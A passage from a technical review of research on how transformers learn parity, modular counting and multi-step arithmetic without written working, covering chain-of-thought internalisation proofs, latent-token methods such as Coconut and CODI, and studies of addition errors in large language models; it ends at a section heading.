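Ordinary training also failed in practice. Kim and Suzuki trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 examples to compute the parity of a hidden set of 32 bits out of 64. The network trained on answers alone stopped improving almost immediately, and adding layers did not help. It ran as many passes as the networks trained on written steps, so a lack of computation cannot explain the failure. Networks could learn the task when training included the intermediate parities and supplied the correct earlier steps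 when the network predicted each new one.

Each of those steps is the parity of two earlier values. There are only 2,016 pairs among 64 bits, so the correct pair stands out in the gradient. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with enough examples, a single large update can teach the network all the steps. Their network still has to write the steps before it answers, but two proofs from 2026 show that further training can remove them.

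### Building up parity in pairs

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang and colleagues arrange the written steps as a tree. The tree combines neighbouring hidden bits into pairs, the pairs into groups of four, and so on until one value remains. For k hidden bits, where k is a power of two, their network has log₂ k layers and learns in log₂ k stages.

With eight hidden bits, this takes three layers and three stages. If those bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, the parities of the pairs are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the parities of the groups of four are 1 and 0, and the answer is 1.

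| Stage | Steps available to the network | Blanked steps | What the new layer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pairs 1 0 1 1, fours 1 0 | None | The first layer finds the two input bits in each pair |
| 2 | Fours 1 0 | Pairs | The second layer combines the first layer's pairs into fours |
| 3 | None | Pairs and fours | The third layer combines the fours into the answer |

By the end, the network computes all seven parities internally. Removing the steps one at a time would take seven stages.

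The proof uses one update per stage. The number of examples needed for each stage grows only slightly faster than the square of the input length. Once a layer has learned its pairs, its gradient almost vanishes, and rounding the weights to whole numbers after each update removes the small change the gradient still causes. Later stages therefore leave the earlier layers unchanged.

This method replaces each removed step with a blank, whereas the method of Deng and colleagues shortens the text. At test time the network still produces its answer in one pass, but with eight hidden bits it has seven extra positions to compute in. Its success therefore does not show that a network without those positions could do the same.

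Huang and colleagues also trained a four-layer version on 30-bit inputs with 16 hidden bits. After 2,000 updates of 500 examples each, it answered all 2,000 held-out examples correctly. Training covered at most a million of about a billion possible inputs, so the network had not simply stored the answers. For each step in the tree, the attention weights concentrated on the two correct earlier values.

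### Adding one hidden bit at a time

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar result for a network with one layer, using running parities as the written steps and removing them one at a time from the front. At the position that eventually produces the answer, their simplified network computes:

output = f(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_d x_d)

Here x_1 to x_d are the input bits and w_1 to w_d are the weights that training adjusts. The fixed function f is 0 at even whole numbers, 1 at odd ones, and linear in between. In the five-bit example, where the hidden positions are the first, third and fourth, the weights change as follows.

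| Phase | What this position must predict | Weights at the end of the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first hidden bit | −1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | The parity of the first two hidden bits | −1, 0, −1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | The parity of all three hidden bits | −1, 0, −1, −1, 0 |

For 1 0 1 1 0, the final weighted sum is −3, which is odd, so the output is 1.

In each phase, the network has to learn to add only one new bit to a parity it already computes. The error falls steadily as the weight on that bit moves from 0 to −1, so training rewards partial progress, which training on answers alone does not. With high probability, the finished network is correct on every possible input. The number of examples per phase grows roughly with the cube of the input length, and the number of updates per phase grows in proportion to the length.

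Both proofs depend on simplifications that make the training process possible to analyse.

| | Huang and colleagues | Tsilivis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers for k hidden bits | log₂ k | 1 |
| Training stages | log₂ k | k |
| What training adjusts | Attention weights that depend only on position | Attention weights that depend only on position |
| Fixed function in place of the MLP | Gives the parity of two bits | Gives the parity of any whole number |
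| Other simplifications | Gates that assign each layer to one level of the tree, a mask that limits each step to lower levels, rounding after every update | No requirement that attention weights add up to one, rounding after each phase, special starting weights for writing the steps |

In a small experiment with 20 bits, nine of them hidden, Tsilivis and colleagues found that their network also learned without the rounding. The fixed function matters more than the rounding because, in both proofs, it supplies the arithmetic and the network only has to find the right positions. The written steps also reveal those positions gradually. For instance, the first running parity is a copy of the first hidden bit.

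Tsilivis and colleagues also tested an ordinary fully connected network, which had to learn the arithmetic as well as which bits to use. It received 25 bits and had to give the parity of a hidden set of 12, and 10% of the training answers were wrong. With wrong answers in the data, no known efficient method can learn parity from answers alone. The network initially received 11 running parities as extra inputs, which the researchers replaced with random bits one by one. It learned to answer without them, while a network trained for equally long without this help failed. The result, from only three runs per method, suggests that the benefit does not depend on a built-in parity function.

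### Counters in ordinary transformers

Tsilivis and colleagues then trained more standard transformers to track states over 15, 20 or 25 inputs. Most of the tasks were modular counters. In another, called S3, each input rearranges three objects, for example by swapping two of them. The order of the rearrangements matters, so adding up the inputs does not give the answer.

The main networks had four layers. Training on the counter task used 50,000 updates of 128 new sequences each, and training on S3 used 200,000. Nearly every run either solved its task or stayed close to chance, so the researchers reported how many of 30 runs exceeded 95% accuracy.

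| Training | Familiar inputs | Inputs with unusually large totals |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Failed | Failed |
| Written steps | Succeeded | Succeeded, with little or no drop |
| Steps removed from the front | Often succeeded | Succeeded much less often |

On the counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, removing steps from the front worked in about a third of runs, while removing them from the end never worked. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that removing steps from the front keeps the difficult calculation at one position in the text, whereas removing them from the end moves it at every stage, so the network has to keep relearning where to perform it. Deng and colleagues gave a different explanation for multiplication, and neither explanation has been tested.

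#### Width and depth

If a network moved each written step into its own layer, tracking 25 inputs would take about 25 layers. Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks with 4, 10 and 25 layers on the counter modulo 7, matching their total parameters at about 5, 12 or 20 million. At 20 million parameters, the MLPs had 4,096 units in the four-layer network and 512 in the 25-layer network.

Extra width helped more than extra depth, and the 25-layer networks did poorly. Some one-layer networks also learned counters when training kept every second state, then every third, and so on. With only one layer, these networks cannot be carrying out the written procedure one layer at a time. The poor results with 25 layers are weaker evidence against that explanation, because deep, narrow networks may be harder to train for other reasons.

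#### Prime moduli

Counters with a prime modulus were harder to learn by removing steps. Over 25 inputs, networks succeeded less often modulo 11 and 13 than modulo 14, 15 and 16. Increasing the MLP width from 256 to 2,048 raised the success rate overall but did not remove this difference.

Tsilivis and colleagues offer an explanation based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which McCracken and colleagues also used to describe modular addition. A network can count modulo 15 by counting modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately and combining the results, but it cannot split a count modulo 11 like this. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a suitable network exists whose MLP width depends on the sum of the separate moduli.

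| Modulus | Separate counts | MLP width in the construction |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 50 |
| 13 | 13 | 58 |
| 14 | 2 and 7 | 44 |
| 15 | 3 and 5 | 40 |
| 16 | 16 | 70 |

This fits the results for 14 and 15 but not for 16. The construction cannot split 16, which is a power of a single prime, so it needs more width for 16 than for 11 or 13, yet the networks learned 16 more easily. The construction shows only that certain weights exist, and its link to how easily training finds them is still a conjecture.

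### Exact solutions with few layers

Liu and colleagues had already proved that every task of this kind has a shallow parallel solution. Their general method treats each input as a rule that turns any current state into a new one. It combines neighbouring rules in pairs, so 16 rules become eight, then four, two and one, which takes about four layers. Doubling the number of inputs adds one more layer. The method works even when the order of the inputs matters, as in S3.

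Many tasks can be solved at a depth that does not grow with the number of inputs. For parity without hidden positions, one layer is enough. An attention head weights all inputs equally to compute the fraction that are ones, which gives the count, and the MLP determines whether the count is odd.

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers on 19 tracking tasks with 100 inputs each. For every task, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99% of states correctly at some depth between 1 and 16 layers. Typical runs could be much worse. The median four-layer parity network predicted 80.9% of states correctly, while the best predicted 100%.

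Liu and colleagues trained these networks to predict the correct state after every input, not just the last one. Each sequence therefore contained 100 questions, the first trivial and the rest gradually harder. This may explain why the networks succeeded without writing intermediate states for later use, while answer-only training failed in the experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues. When Liu and colleagues hid more of the correct states during training, accuracy fell on S5, the task of tracking five rearranged objects, but not on parity.

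### Why an exact solution can fail on unusual inputs

A network that computes parity by counting may handle only the counts that were common in training. In 40 random bits, the number of ones is usually close to 20 and exceeds 30 only about once in 3,000 sequences.

Liu and colleagues trained parity networks on 40-bit sequences and then changed the proportion of ones without changing the length. Accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from one half. It was also lower for counts of ones that were less common in training, as expected if the networks were counting.

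The networks made more errors on low counts than on high ones. During training, low counts mostly occurred near the start of a sequence, so the networks had probably learned to associate them with early positions. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a stored state after each input, had perfect accuracy throughout.

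#### Accuracy falls as steps are removed

The shifted tests of Tsilivis and colleagues also changed the totals but not the length. The counter modulo 3 received 0, 1 and 2 equally often in training, but 4%, 32% and 64% of the time in the shifted test. Over 25 inputs, this raises the average total from 25 to 40, which only about one in 8,000 training sequences reaches.

The shift hardly affects a network that writes every state. At each step, the network adds one of three inputs to one of three states, and all nine combinations are common in training. The shifted sequences contain the same combinations in different proportions. Without the written steps, a network that adds all the inputs first has to find the remainder of totals up to 50, including many that were rare in training.

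Tsilivis and colleagues followed one run on the counter modulo 3 and another on the counter modulo 4. In both, accuracy on shifted inputs fell as they removed more steps. Across many runs on the counters modulo 2, 3 and 5, networks that were perfect on familiar inputs often did badly on shifted ones. Adding layers helped modulo 2, but the weakness remained modulo 3 and 5. These networks therefore did not meet the researchers' own strict definition of internalisation.

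The researchers hypothesise that the MLP fails to learn a reliable remainder operation for many inputs at once. The pattern of errors supports this, because larger totals caused trouble. They should have caused little if the networks had combined neighbouring inputs in pairs and taken a remainder each time, since every operation would then have involved only small, familiar numbers. The researchers have not confirmed the explanation by patching hidden states.

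This also explains why the proof for the one-layer parity network shows no loss of robustness. The network's fixed function gives the correct parity for every whole number, so the network doesn't have to learn that mapping from examples. A multiplication network has no such guarantee, so if it relies on the running column value, it may fail on values that were rare in training, even when the operands are no longer than usual.

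#### Longer sequences

Tsilivis and colleagues report no test on longer sequences. Their networks also learned a separate vector for each position, which caused failures on longer operands in the addition experiments.

Liu and colleagues trained networks to predict every state, then tested them on sequences longer than those in training. Accuracy on parity dropped sharply. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped but did not solve the problem, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause. Longer sequences also usually contain more ones, which gives the MLP unfamiliar counts.

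Transformers that wrote each state after the corresponding input, and whose attention favoured recent tokens, still made no errors on longer sequences or on sequences with unusual proportions of ones. Writing the states did not guarantee this, because a network can ignore them and count the inputs. Favouring recent tokens encourages it to use the last state. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that a language model trained to carry its state forward through a recurrent mechanism did better on longer parity and variable-tracking problems than one that wrote out its reasoning.

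#### Keeping the written method available

Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network on a random mixture of all the stages instead of removing steps in order. A marker in each question gave the length of the required answer, and the same network learned both to answer directly and to write every state. When it wrote every state, it did better on shifted inputs than a network that had gone through the stages in order. The network trained in order did not recover its earlier accuracy even when allowed to write its steps. The loss of robustness therefore comes partly from no longer practising the written method, and keeping some full examples in training can reduce it.

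## Multi-step sums answered without written steps

A calculation can have many steps even if every number in it is small, so length here means the number of steps, not the number of digits. The chain a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b has three steps. A network that writes only c must either work out a and b in its hidden states or find c without them.

### Matching familiar cases

Two earlier studies of ordinary arithmetic suggested that networks often reuse familiar cases instead of learning a general method. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions and answers, with up to 3 × 3 and 4 × 2 digits. Accuracy was high on new problems of the trained sizes but fell sharply on larger ones. Extending training to 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, produced no late jump in accuracy like the one seen in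 modular addition. Training on written steps gave the same pattern.

Dziri and colleagues treated each calculation as a graph of intermediate results. For every result in the model's written working, they checked how often the same result, reached in the same way, appeared in the training data. Matches were much more common for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that the model matches pieces of calculations it has seen in training.

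This evidence is correlational, and the common pieces may also be the easy ones. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to GPT-3's activations. An exact method that works only at the trained sizes would also fail on larger problems.

They also argue that small errors must build up over a long calculation. But how quickly they build up depends on the error rate, and the controllers in *Differentiable Exact Learning* predicted 15 million multiplication actions in a row without a mistake.

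Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, ran a more direct test by removing examples similar to the test sums from training, which should make a network fail if it relies on them. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. After training on a random 70% of the sums, it got all the others right. They then removed a block of 441 sums with both numbers from 40 to 60. Although training still covered more than 95% of the sums, the network succeeded only near the edges of the block. Similar failures occurred when they moved the block, enlarged the dataset or used larger models.

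However, a block this large also removes the examples needed to learn part of the column rule. It contains every sum in which both tens digits are 4 or 5, so four of the 100 possible digit pairs never appear in the tens column during training. With a block from 45 to 55, all four pairs still appeared in training, and GPT-2 made no errors. The success near the edges of the larger block still favours case matching, because many of those sums also need the missing pairs.

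When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out its working, it made errors on sums that needed steps missing from its training data. For example, it solved 42 + 43 but not 47 + 48, which needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. They had more success when they put a program for column addition in the question and trained models to quote each line as they applied it. After training on only 100 such examples, with up to five digits, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of 12-digit sums right.

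The removal test shows what a network learns from data with a gap. A network trained on a random sample may still have learned a general rule, as Nanda and colleagues' modular addition networks did.

### Sums in a fixed order

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combined tests on longer problems with activation patching. The researchers trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on the answers to chains of one to five additions and subtractions. All arithmetic was modulo 23, so every number was a single token. They excluded test problems that shared more than their first step with the start of a training problem, so the network could not recall intermediate results from training.

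When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the network, trained on answers alone, got 100% of new problems right at the trained lengths. On longer problems, it got 99% right with six steps and nearly 90% with seven.

To see how the network worked, Lin and colleagues changed the first number in a problem and copied hidden states from the changed run into the original one. The states that affected the answer were at the end of each step, in deeper layers for each successive step. This is consistent with the network finishing one step before using its result in the next.

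A second test checked what those states contained. In a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, the value of d is 15. Changing the first two steps to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10 changes a but leaves d at 15, while changing them to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4 makes d 9. Beyond the second step, copying states between runs had little effect if d was the same in both and a larger effect if it differed. The network was therefore passing on the value of d rather than the numbers used to compute it.

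Lin and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step took up six tokens, and a limit of six tokens reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy recovered quickly once the limit was long enough for each step to attend to the previous step's result.

### Sums in a varied order

When the steps are in a fixed order, the variable in each step always comes from the step just before it, so the network never has to look it up by name. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the steps in training, the network had to work out which step came next. Its accuracy fell to about 40% on five-step problems, even when the test problems were in the original order.

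The errors depended on where the variables stood. In b = a − 3, the network has to subtract a number, but in b = 3 − a, it has to subtract a variable. The difference is clear if each step is written as:

s_t = σ_t × s_(t−1) + n_t (mod 23)

Here s_t is the new result and n_t is the signed number in the step. The factor σ_t is −1 if the step subtracts the variable and 1 otherwise. If no step subtracts a variable, the answer is the sum of all the signed numbers, and their order does not matter. The example at the start becomes 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. Lin and colleagues call this chaining the numbers.

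Subtracting a variable reverses the sign of every term in it. If the middle step is b = 3 − a, the answer is 4 + 3 − (6 + 2) = −1, or 22 modulo 23. The network now has to subtract 6 and 2, although neither has a minus sign in front of it. To do this in a shuffled problem, it must work out which numbers belong to a.

The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on shuffled steps when they solve five-step problems with the steps in forward order. The first row is calculated from how Lin and colleagues generated their data.

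| | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of five-step training problems | 32% | 42% | 21% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 24 layers, already trained on text | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 5% |
| Same, with 20 times as many five-step patterns | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, already trained on text | 100% | 98% | 79% | 62% | 40% |

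The 12-layer network did little better than random guessing (about 4%) once two variables were subtracted. It also failed most problems with only one subtracted variable, although these were the most common kind in training, so a shortage of examples cannot explain its failure. A network trained in fixed order had nearly the same accuracy on seven-step problems however many variables were subtracted.

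Patching also supports the chaining account. In three-step problems without a subtracted variable, only states at the numbers and the output affected the answer. When a step subtracted a variable, the state at the variable's name also affected it. Lin and colleagues ran this test on the 24-layer network because the smaller one made too many errors.

Chaining describes the larger networks less well. They solved most forward-order problems with two or three subtracted variables, which they could not have done by adding up the signed numbers. The order of the steps also mattered greatly for the 24-layer network, whose accuracy with three subtracted variables was 97% in forward order but 6% in reverse. Lin and colleagues conclude that more data does not remove the basic flaw, but given the rise from 5% to 47% on the rarest problems, it is unclear how much even more data would help.

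#### The same test on large language models

Lin and colleagues also gave three-step problems to four language models from 2024 and told them to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variable to about 30% with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B showed the same trend. Problems in everyday language gave similar results, with Claude's accuracy falling from 98% to 35% on questions about numbers of apples.

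The number of steps alone does not explain this, because GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. The small network showed a similar pattern, but Lin and colleagues tested only these models' answers, so the models may fail for a different reason. Newer models may do better.

### Replacing written steps with hidden tokens

Some networks make several extra passes between reading the question and answering, without writing out any steps. The input to each extra pass is the final hidden state from the previous pass, in place of a word or digit. Researchers call these inputs latent or continuous thoughts, but "hidden tokens" is a more neutral name. Stepwise internalisation does not give the network these extra passes.

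Coconut, introduced in 2024, trains such networks in stages. At each stage, hidden tokens replace more of the written steps, and the network learns to predict the text that remains. CODI, from 2025, has only one stage. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, describe how it trains the same network in two modes:

- **Teacher mode:** the network writes the steps and then the answer, and the teacher loss counts errors in both.
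- **Student mode:** the network produces a fixed number of hidden tokens and then the answer, and the student loss counts only errors in the answer.

A third term compares the hidden states of the two modes just before the answer:

total loss = teacher loss + student loss + |student state − teacher state|

The third term moves the student state towards the teacher state, but not the reverse. The teacher state comes after all the written steps, so the student has to reach a similar state without writing them.

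### Where the intermediate results are

Liang and Pan trained small three-layer networks with CODI and six hidden tokens. The task starts with s_1 = x_1 and repeats one rule:

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 4, 6 and 9, s_2 is 25 and the answer, s_3, is 226 modulo 50, or 26.

On these two-step problems, probes could read s_2 from all six hidden tokens, but the network mostly relied on the early ones. Liang and Pan took two problems with the same last input but different values of s_2, and copied the state at a single hidden token from one problem into the other. The network then gave the source problem's answer in 80% of cases when they copied the first hidden token, but in only 0.5% when they copied the fifth.

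The last input took a different route, with attention carrying it directly to the position that produces the answer. Its value was not readable in the hidden tokens. When Liang and Pan corrupted this input, restoring the correct state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of the lost accuracy, while restoring the states at the hidden tokens recovered none.

This bypass is not necessarily a shortcut, meaning a rule that fails on new inputs. The last input is needed only once, to combine it with s_2, so it does not have to pass through the hidden tokens. The network still relied on those tokens, since accuracy fell to 3.8% when Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to them and to the markers around them.

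#### Longer chains

On three-step problems, most runs formed both intermediate results. On problems with four or more steps, even as many as 31, probes usually found only the last one or two intermediate results before the answer. Adding hidden tokens or layers did not reliably restore the earlier ones. These networks had trained on every length up to the one tested, so unfamiliar length does not explain the missing results.

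Liang and Pan explain this by how many of the earlier steps the answer depends on. Modulo 50, multiplying by 10 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about earlier steps is lost. More than half of the inputs from 1 to 49 share a factor with 50, and multiplying by any of them also gives some different states the same result. A network can therefore often get the answer from the last few steps. With a prime modulus, multiplying by any of the inputs keeps different states distinct, so the answer depends on every step.

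The accuracy figures broadly fit this explanation. They cover all lengths up to 32 inputs.

| Modulus | Answers only | CODI | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 5% | 9% | 100% |
| 47 (prime) | 2% | 8% | 91% |
| 48 | 46% | 91% | 100% |
| 49 | 9% | 20% | 100% |
| 50 | 26% | 44% | 100% |

The result for 49 is low because only multiples of 7 merge states, and few inputs are multiples of 7. Liang and Pan also replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary tables that map 50 states to one another. On long chains, the last intermediate result was readable when some tables merged states but not when none did, so the effect is not specific to prime numbers. Merging cannot explain why Tsilivis and colleagues found prime moduli harder for counters, because adding never merges states.

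Training on written steps mattered more than matching hidden states. When Liang and Pan removed only the third loss term, which matches hidden states, the last intermediate result still appeared in the hidden tokens. It no longer appeared when they also removed the teacher loss, which trains the model on written steps.

### Removing or corrupting the hidden tokens

Liang and Pan's two-step task required the hidden tokens, but not every task does. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, tested networks on GSM8K word problems and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that typically give facts such as "every zumpus is a jompus" and ask which of two categories someone belongs to. Just before the network answered, the researchers added random noise more than 100 times the size of the hidden token it altered. Aswal, Ferraz and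 colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the hidden tokens instead. Both studies included GPT-2, so their results are easy to compare.

| GPT-2 network | Task | Normal accuracy (Aswal and colleagues) | Tokens removed | Normal accuracy (Cui and colleagues) | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | GSM8K | 35.7% | 7.7% | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| CODI | GSM8K | 41.8% | 25.6% | 43.6% | 8.9% |
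| Coconut | ProsQA | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 89.0% |
| CODI | ProsQA | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.8% | 80.8% |

The results depended most on the task. On ProsQA, both networks did almost as well without useful hidden tokens, which suggests that they worked out the answer directly from the question. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the simple, repetitive structure of the puzzles. On GSM8K, both networks lost accuracy, and in both tests Coconut lost a larger share of its normal accuracy than CODI.

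CODI kept more than half of its GSM8K accuracy when the tokens were absent but only a fifth when they were noisy. Without the tokens, the network can still try to answer from the question, but extreme noise can disrupt the rest of the computation. Cui and colleagues found that the same noise reduced GPT-2's ProsQA accuracy from 81% to 0% when the model wrote out its steps. Guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so the noise must have done more than remove the reasoning.

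Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a gentler intervention in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, setting one hidden token at a time to zero. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several networks, and the effect varied by token. On CommonsenseQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. These figures are not directly comparable with losses of accuracy, because they also count changes from one wrong answer to another. The remaining tokens may also compensate for the zeroed one.

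Li and colleagues also measured how changing one step affected the answer predicted at later steps. In networks that wrote their steps, the strongest effects mostly ran from each step to the next. In networks that used hidden tokens, the strongest effects often skipped steps, and in Coconut they often went straight from an early token to the last. The order of the hidden tokens therefore does not reliably show the order of the calculation.

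#### Used or bypassed

Cui and colleagues interpret a model's accuracy without working hidden tokens as a sign that it uses shortcuts. Aswal and colleagues object that a network may use the tokens when they are present and solve the problem another way when they are not. They therefore also used patching, which tests the tokens while they are present. They ran the network on a different problem and restored the states from the original problem at selected positions. On ProsQA, restoring the hidden tokens had almost no effect on the output. On GSM8K, restoring all of them together brought the output closest to the original for both Coconut and CODI.

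For ProsQA, then, patching supports the view that these networks largely bypass the hidden tokens. Aswal and colleagues add that the tokens can still have some influence, since amplifying the parts of Coconut's hidden tokens that most affect the loss changed more ProsQA answers than amplifying random parts did. But they amplified these parts by up to 100 times, so the result doesn't show how the tokens normally affect answers.

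Aswal and colleagues also trained a control network using Coconut's training stages, but with fixed, learned tokens in place of the recycled hidden states. On GSM8K, correct intermediate results were readable at these positions more often than in CODI, although the control network solved only 26% of problems and CODI solved 42%. Readable intermediate results are therefore weak evidence that feeding hidden states back into the network causes step-by-step reasoning.

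### Stronger supervision of the hidden tokens

Neither Coconut nor CODI specifies what each hidden token should contain. Cui and colleagues compared them with two methods that do. SIM-CoT, which they built on CODI, trains a decoder to recover a written step from each hidden token. CoLaR trains hidden tokens to match the average representation of several written tokens. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B.

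| Method | Supervision | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0% | 20.6% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6% | 27.5% | 100% | 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0% | 10.1% | 100% | 97.6% |
| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2% | 3.3% | 98.2% | 60.9% |

CODI and SIM-CoT make the fairest comparison, because SIM-CoT adds supervision to CODI and the two are almost equally accurate on GSM8K without noise. SIM-CoT lost much more accuracy with noise, so the extra supervision made the answer depend more on the hidden tokens. The extra supervision made little difference on ProsQA. CoLaR depended on its hidden tokens in both tasks but was the least accurate method on GSM8K.

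The effect of supervision is less clear in GPT-2. On GSM8K with noise, Coconut kept 11% of its normal accuracy, compared with 17% for SIM-CoT and 15% for CoLaR, even though Coconut had weaker supervision. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) reports that SIM-CoT made the path of GPT-2's hidden states steadier from step to step, but this does not show whether the answer depends on those states. Aswal and colleagues also warn that greater dependence on hidden tokens does not prove that the tokens carry out the intended steps.

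Another way to improve Coconut is to keep examples from earlier stages in the training data. Cui and colleagues found that this raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 34% to 41%. When given fewer hidden tokens than usual, the new network wrote out the remaining steps, whereas the original tended to answer immediately. This may explain an odd result from Aswal and colleagues, whose mixed-stage version of Coconut improved from 31% to 39% when they removed its hidden tokens. Without them, the network may have gone back to writing out its steps.

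## Large language models adding numbers without written working

Most of the networks described so far were trained on little except arithmetic. Large language models learn to add from general text and code, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. Research on how they add is largely split between studies that measure accuracy on long sums and studies that examine the model's internals on sums so short that each number is a single token.

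### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic*, a Google study by Bie, Dick and colleagues (February 2026), gave seven models 100 random addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits. The prompt asked for the sum and added "Write just the answer." Marking was lenient, and a response counted as correct if any string of digits in it matched the sum.

Accuracy fell well below 100% on longer sums in every model except one that could run code, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The exception, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum, and failed only when it skipped this step or miscopied the result. Some models did better at certain lengths than at slightly shorter ones.

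Two kinds of error were especially common:

- **Misaligned operands.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with a shift of up to ten places.
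- **Close carries.** A column adds up to 9, including any incoming carry, and the model carries 1 anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, so a model that misses the carry gives an answer in the twenties.

About 18,000 of the roughly 70,000 answers fitted at least one of these patterns. Close carries were the main problem for Claude Opus 4.1, and misalignment was the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits.

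Some models can generate hidden reasoning before they reply, so asking for just the answer does not rule out written working. The table shows whether each model could do this and what share of its errors fitted one of the two patterns.

| Model | Hidden reasoning | Digits per token | Errors that were misaligned or close carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Only if the user switches it on | Up to three | 87.9% |
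| GPT-4o | None | Up to three | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Yes, in adjustable amounts | Up to three | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, unless the user switches it off | One | 60.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Always on | One | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | One | 55.6% |

Bie and colleagues do not report the reasoning settings they used, so only the results for GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B certainly come from direct answers. Those for Claude Opus 4.1 probably do too, but the other models' scores may include some hidden working.

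#### A cycle of three digits

GPT-5 was more accurate when the operands' number of digits was a multiple of three. This is probably because of its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left and puts any remaining one or two in a final token. It splits 421738 into 421 and 738, but 4217385 into 421, 738 and 5.

A short last token complicates addition. When every token has three digits, two tokens that add up to 1,000 or more produce a carry into the token to their left. When the last token has only one digit, a carry out of it occurs at 10 instead of 1,000, and every token before it has a different place value than it would if the last token had three digits.

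Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell in a three-digit cycle. GPT-4o uses three-digit tokens, and Bie and colleagues inferred that Claude does too, based on how its token count grows with the length of a number. Both models most often shifted an operand by three places, the width of a token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, showed no three-digit cycle and most often shifted an operand by one place.

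This evidence is correlational, since the models differ in many ways besides their tokenisers. Bie and colleagues cite more direct evidence that the grouping matters from a 2024 experiment, in which Singh and Strouse made GPT-4 more accurate by using separators to group the digits from the right. However, the models with one digit per token made more misalignment errors overall, so three-digit tokens may help with alignment except when a shorter token breaks the pattern.

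#### Errors that accumulate with length

Close carries have a simpler relationship to length. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happened in the other columns. If a sum has n close carries, the chance of getting them all right is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

About one column in five adds up to 9 or 10, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries. If the chance of getting each one wrong is p = 5%, the chance of getting them all right is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%.

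| Length of operands | Close carries, on average | All correct if p = 1% | All correct if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 digits | 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 75 digits | 15 | 86% | 46% |
| 100 digits | 20 | 82% | 36% |

To test this model of errors, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p, the chance of an error at each close carry, to match each language model's overall error rate. They checked where the first error occurred. If errors are independent, the chance that it comes after exactly i correct close carries is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The results were often close to this formula, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models made fewer errors at the last close carry than it predicts.

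As in the small addition networks, accuracy can therefore fall with length even if the method stays the same. But the formula doesn't cover misalignment, and the test left out sums with any error other than a close carry.

Columns that nearly produce a carry may be harder than long chains of real carries. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a language model from different stages of post-training. The three versions scored 97% to 100% on sums in which a carry passed through every column, but only 66% to 74% on sums whose digits suggested a long carry chain without forming one. These scores combine results from prompts that asked for a direct answer and prompts that allowed reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about addition without written working.

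### Tests from late 2026

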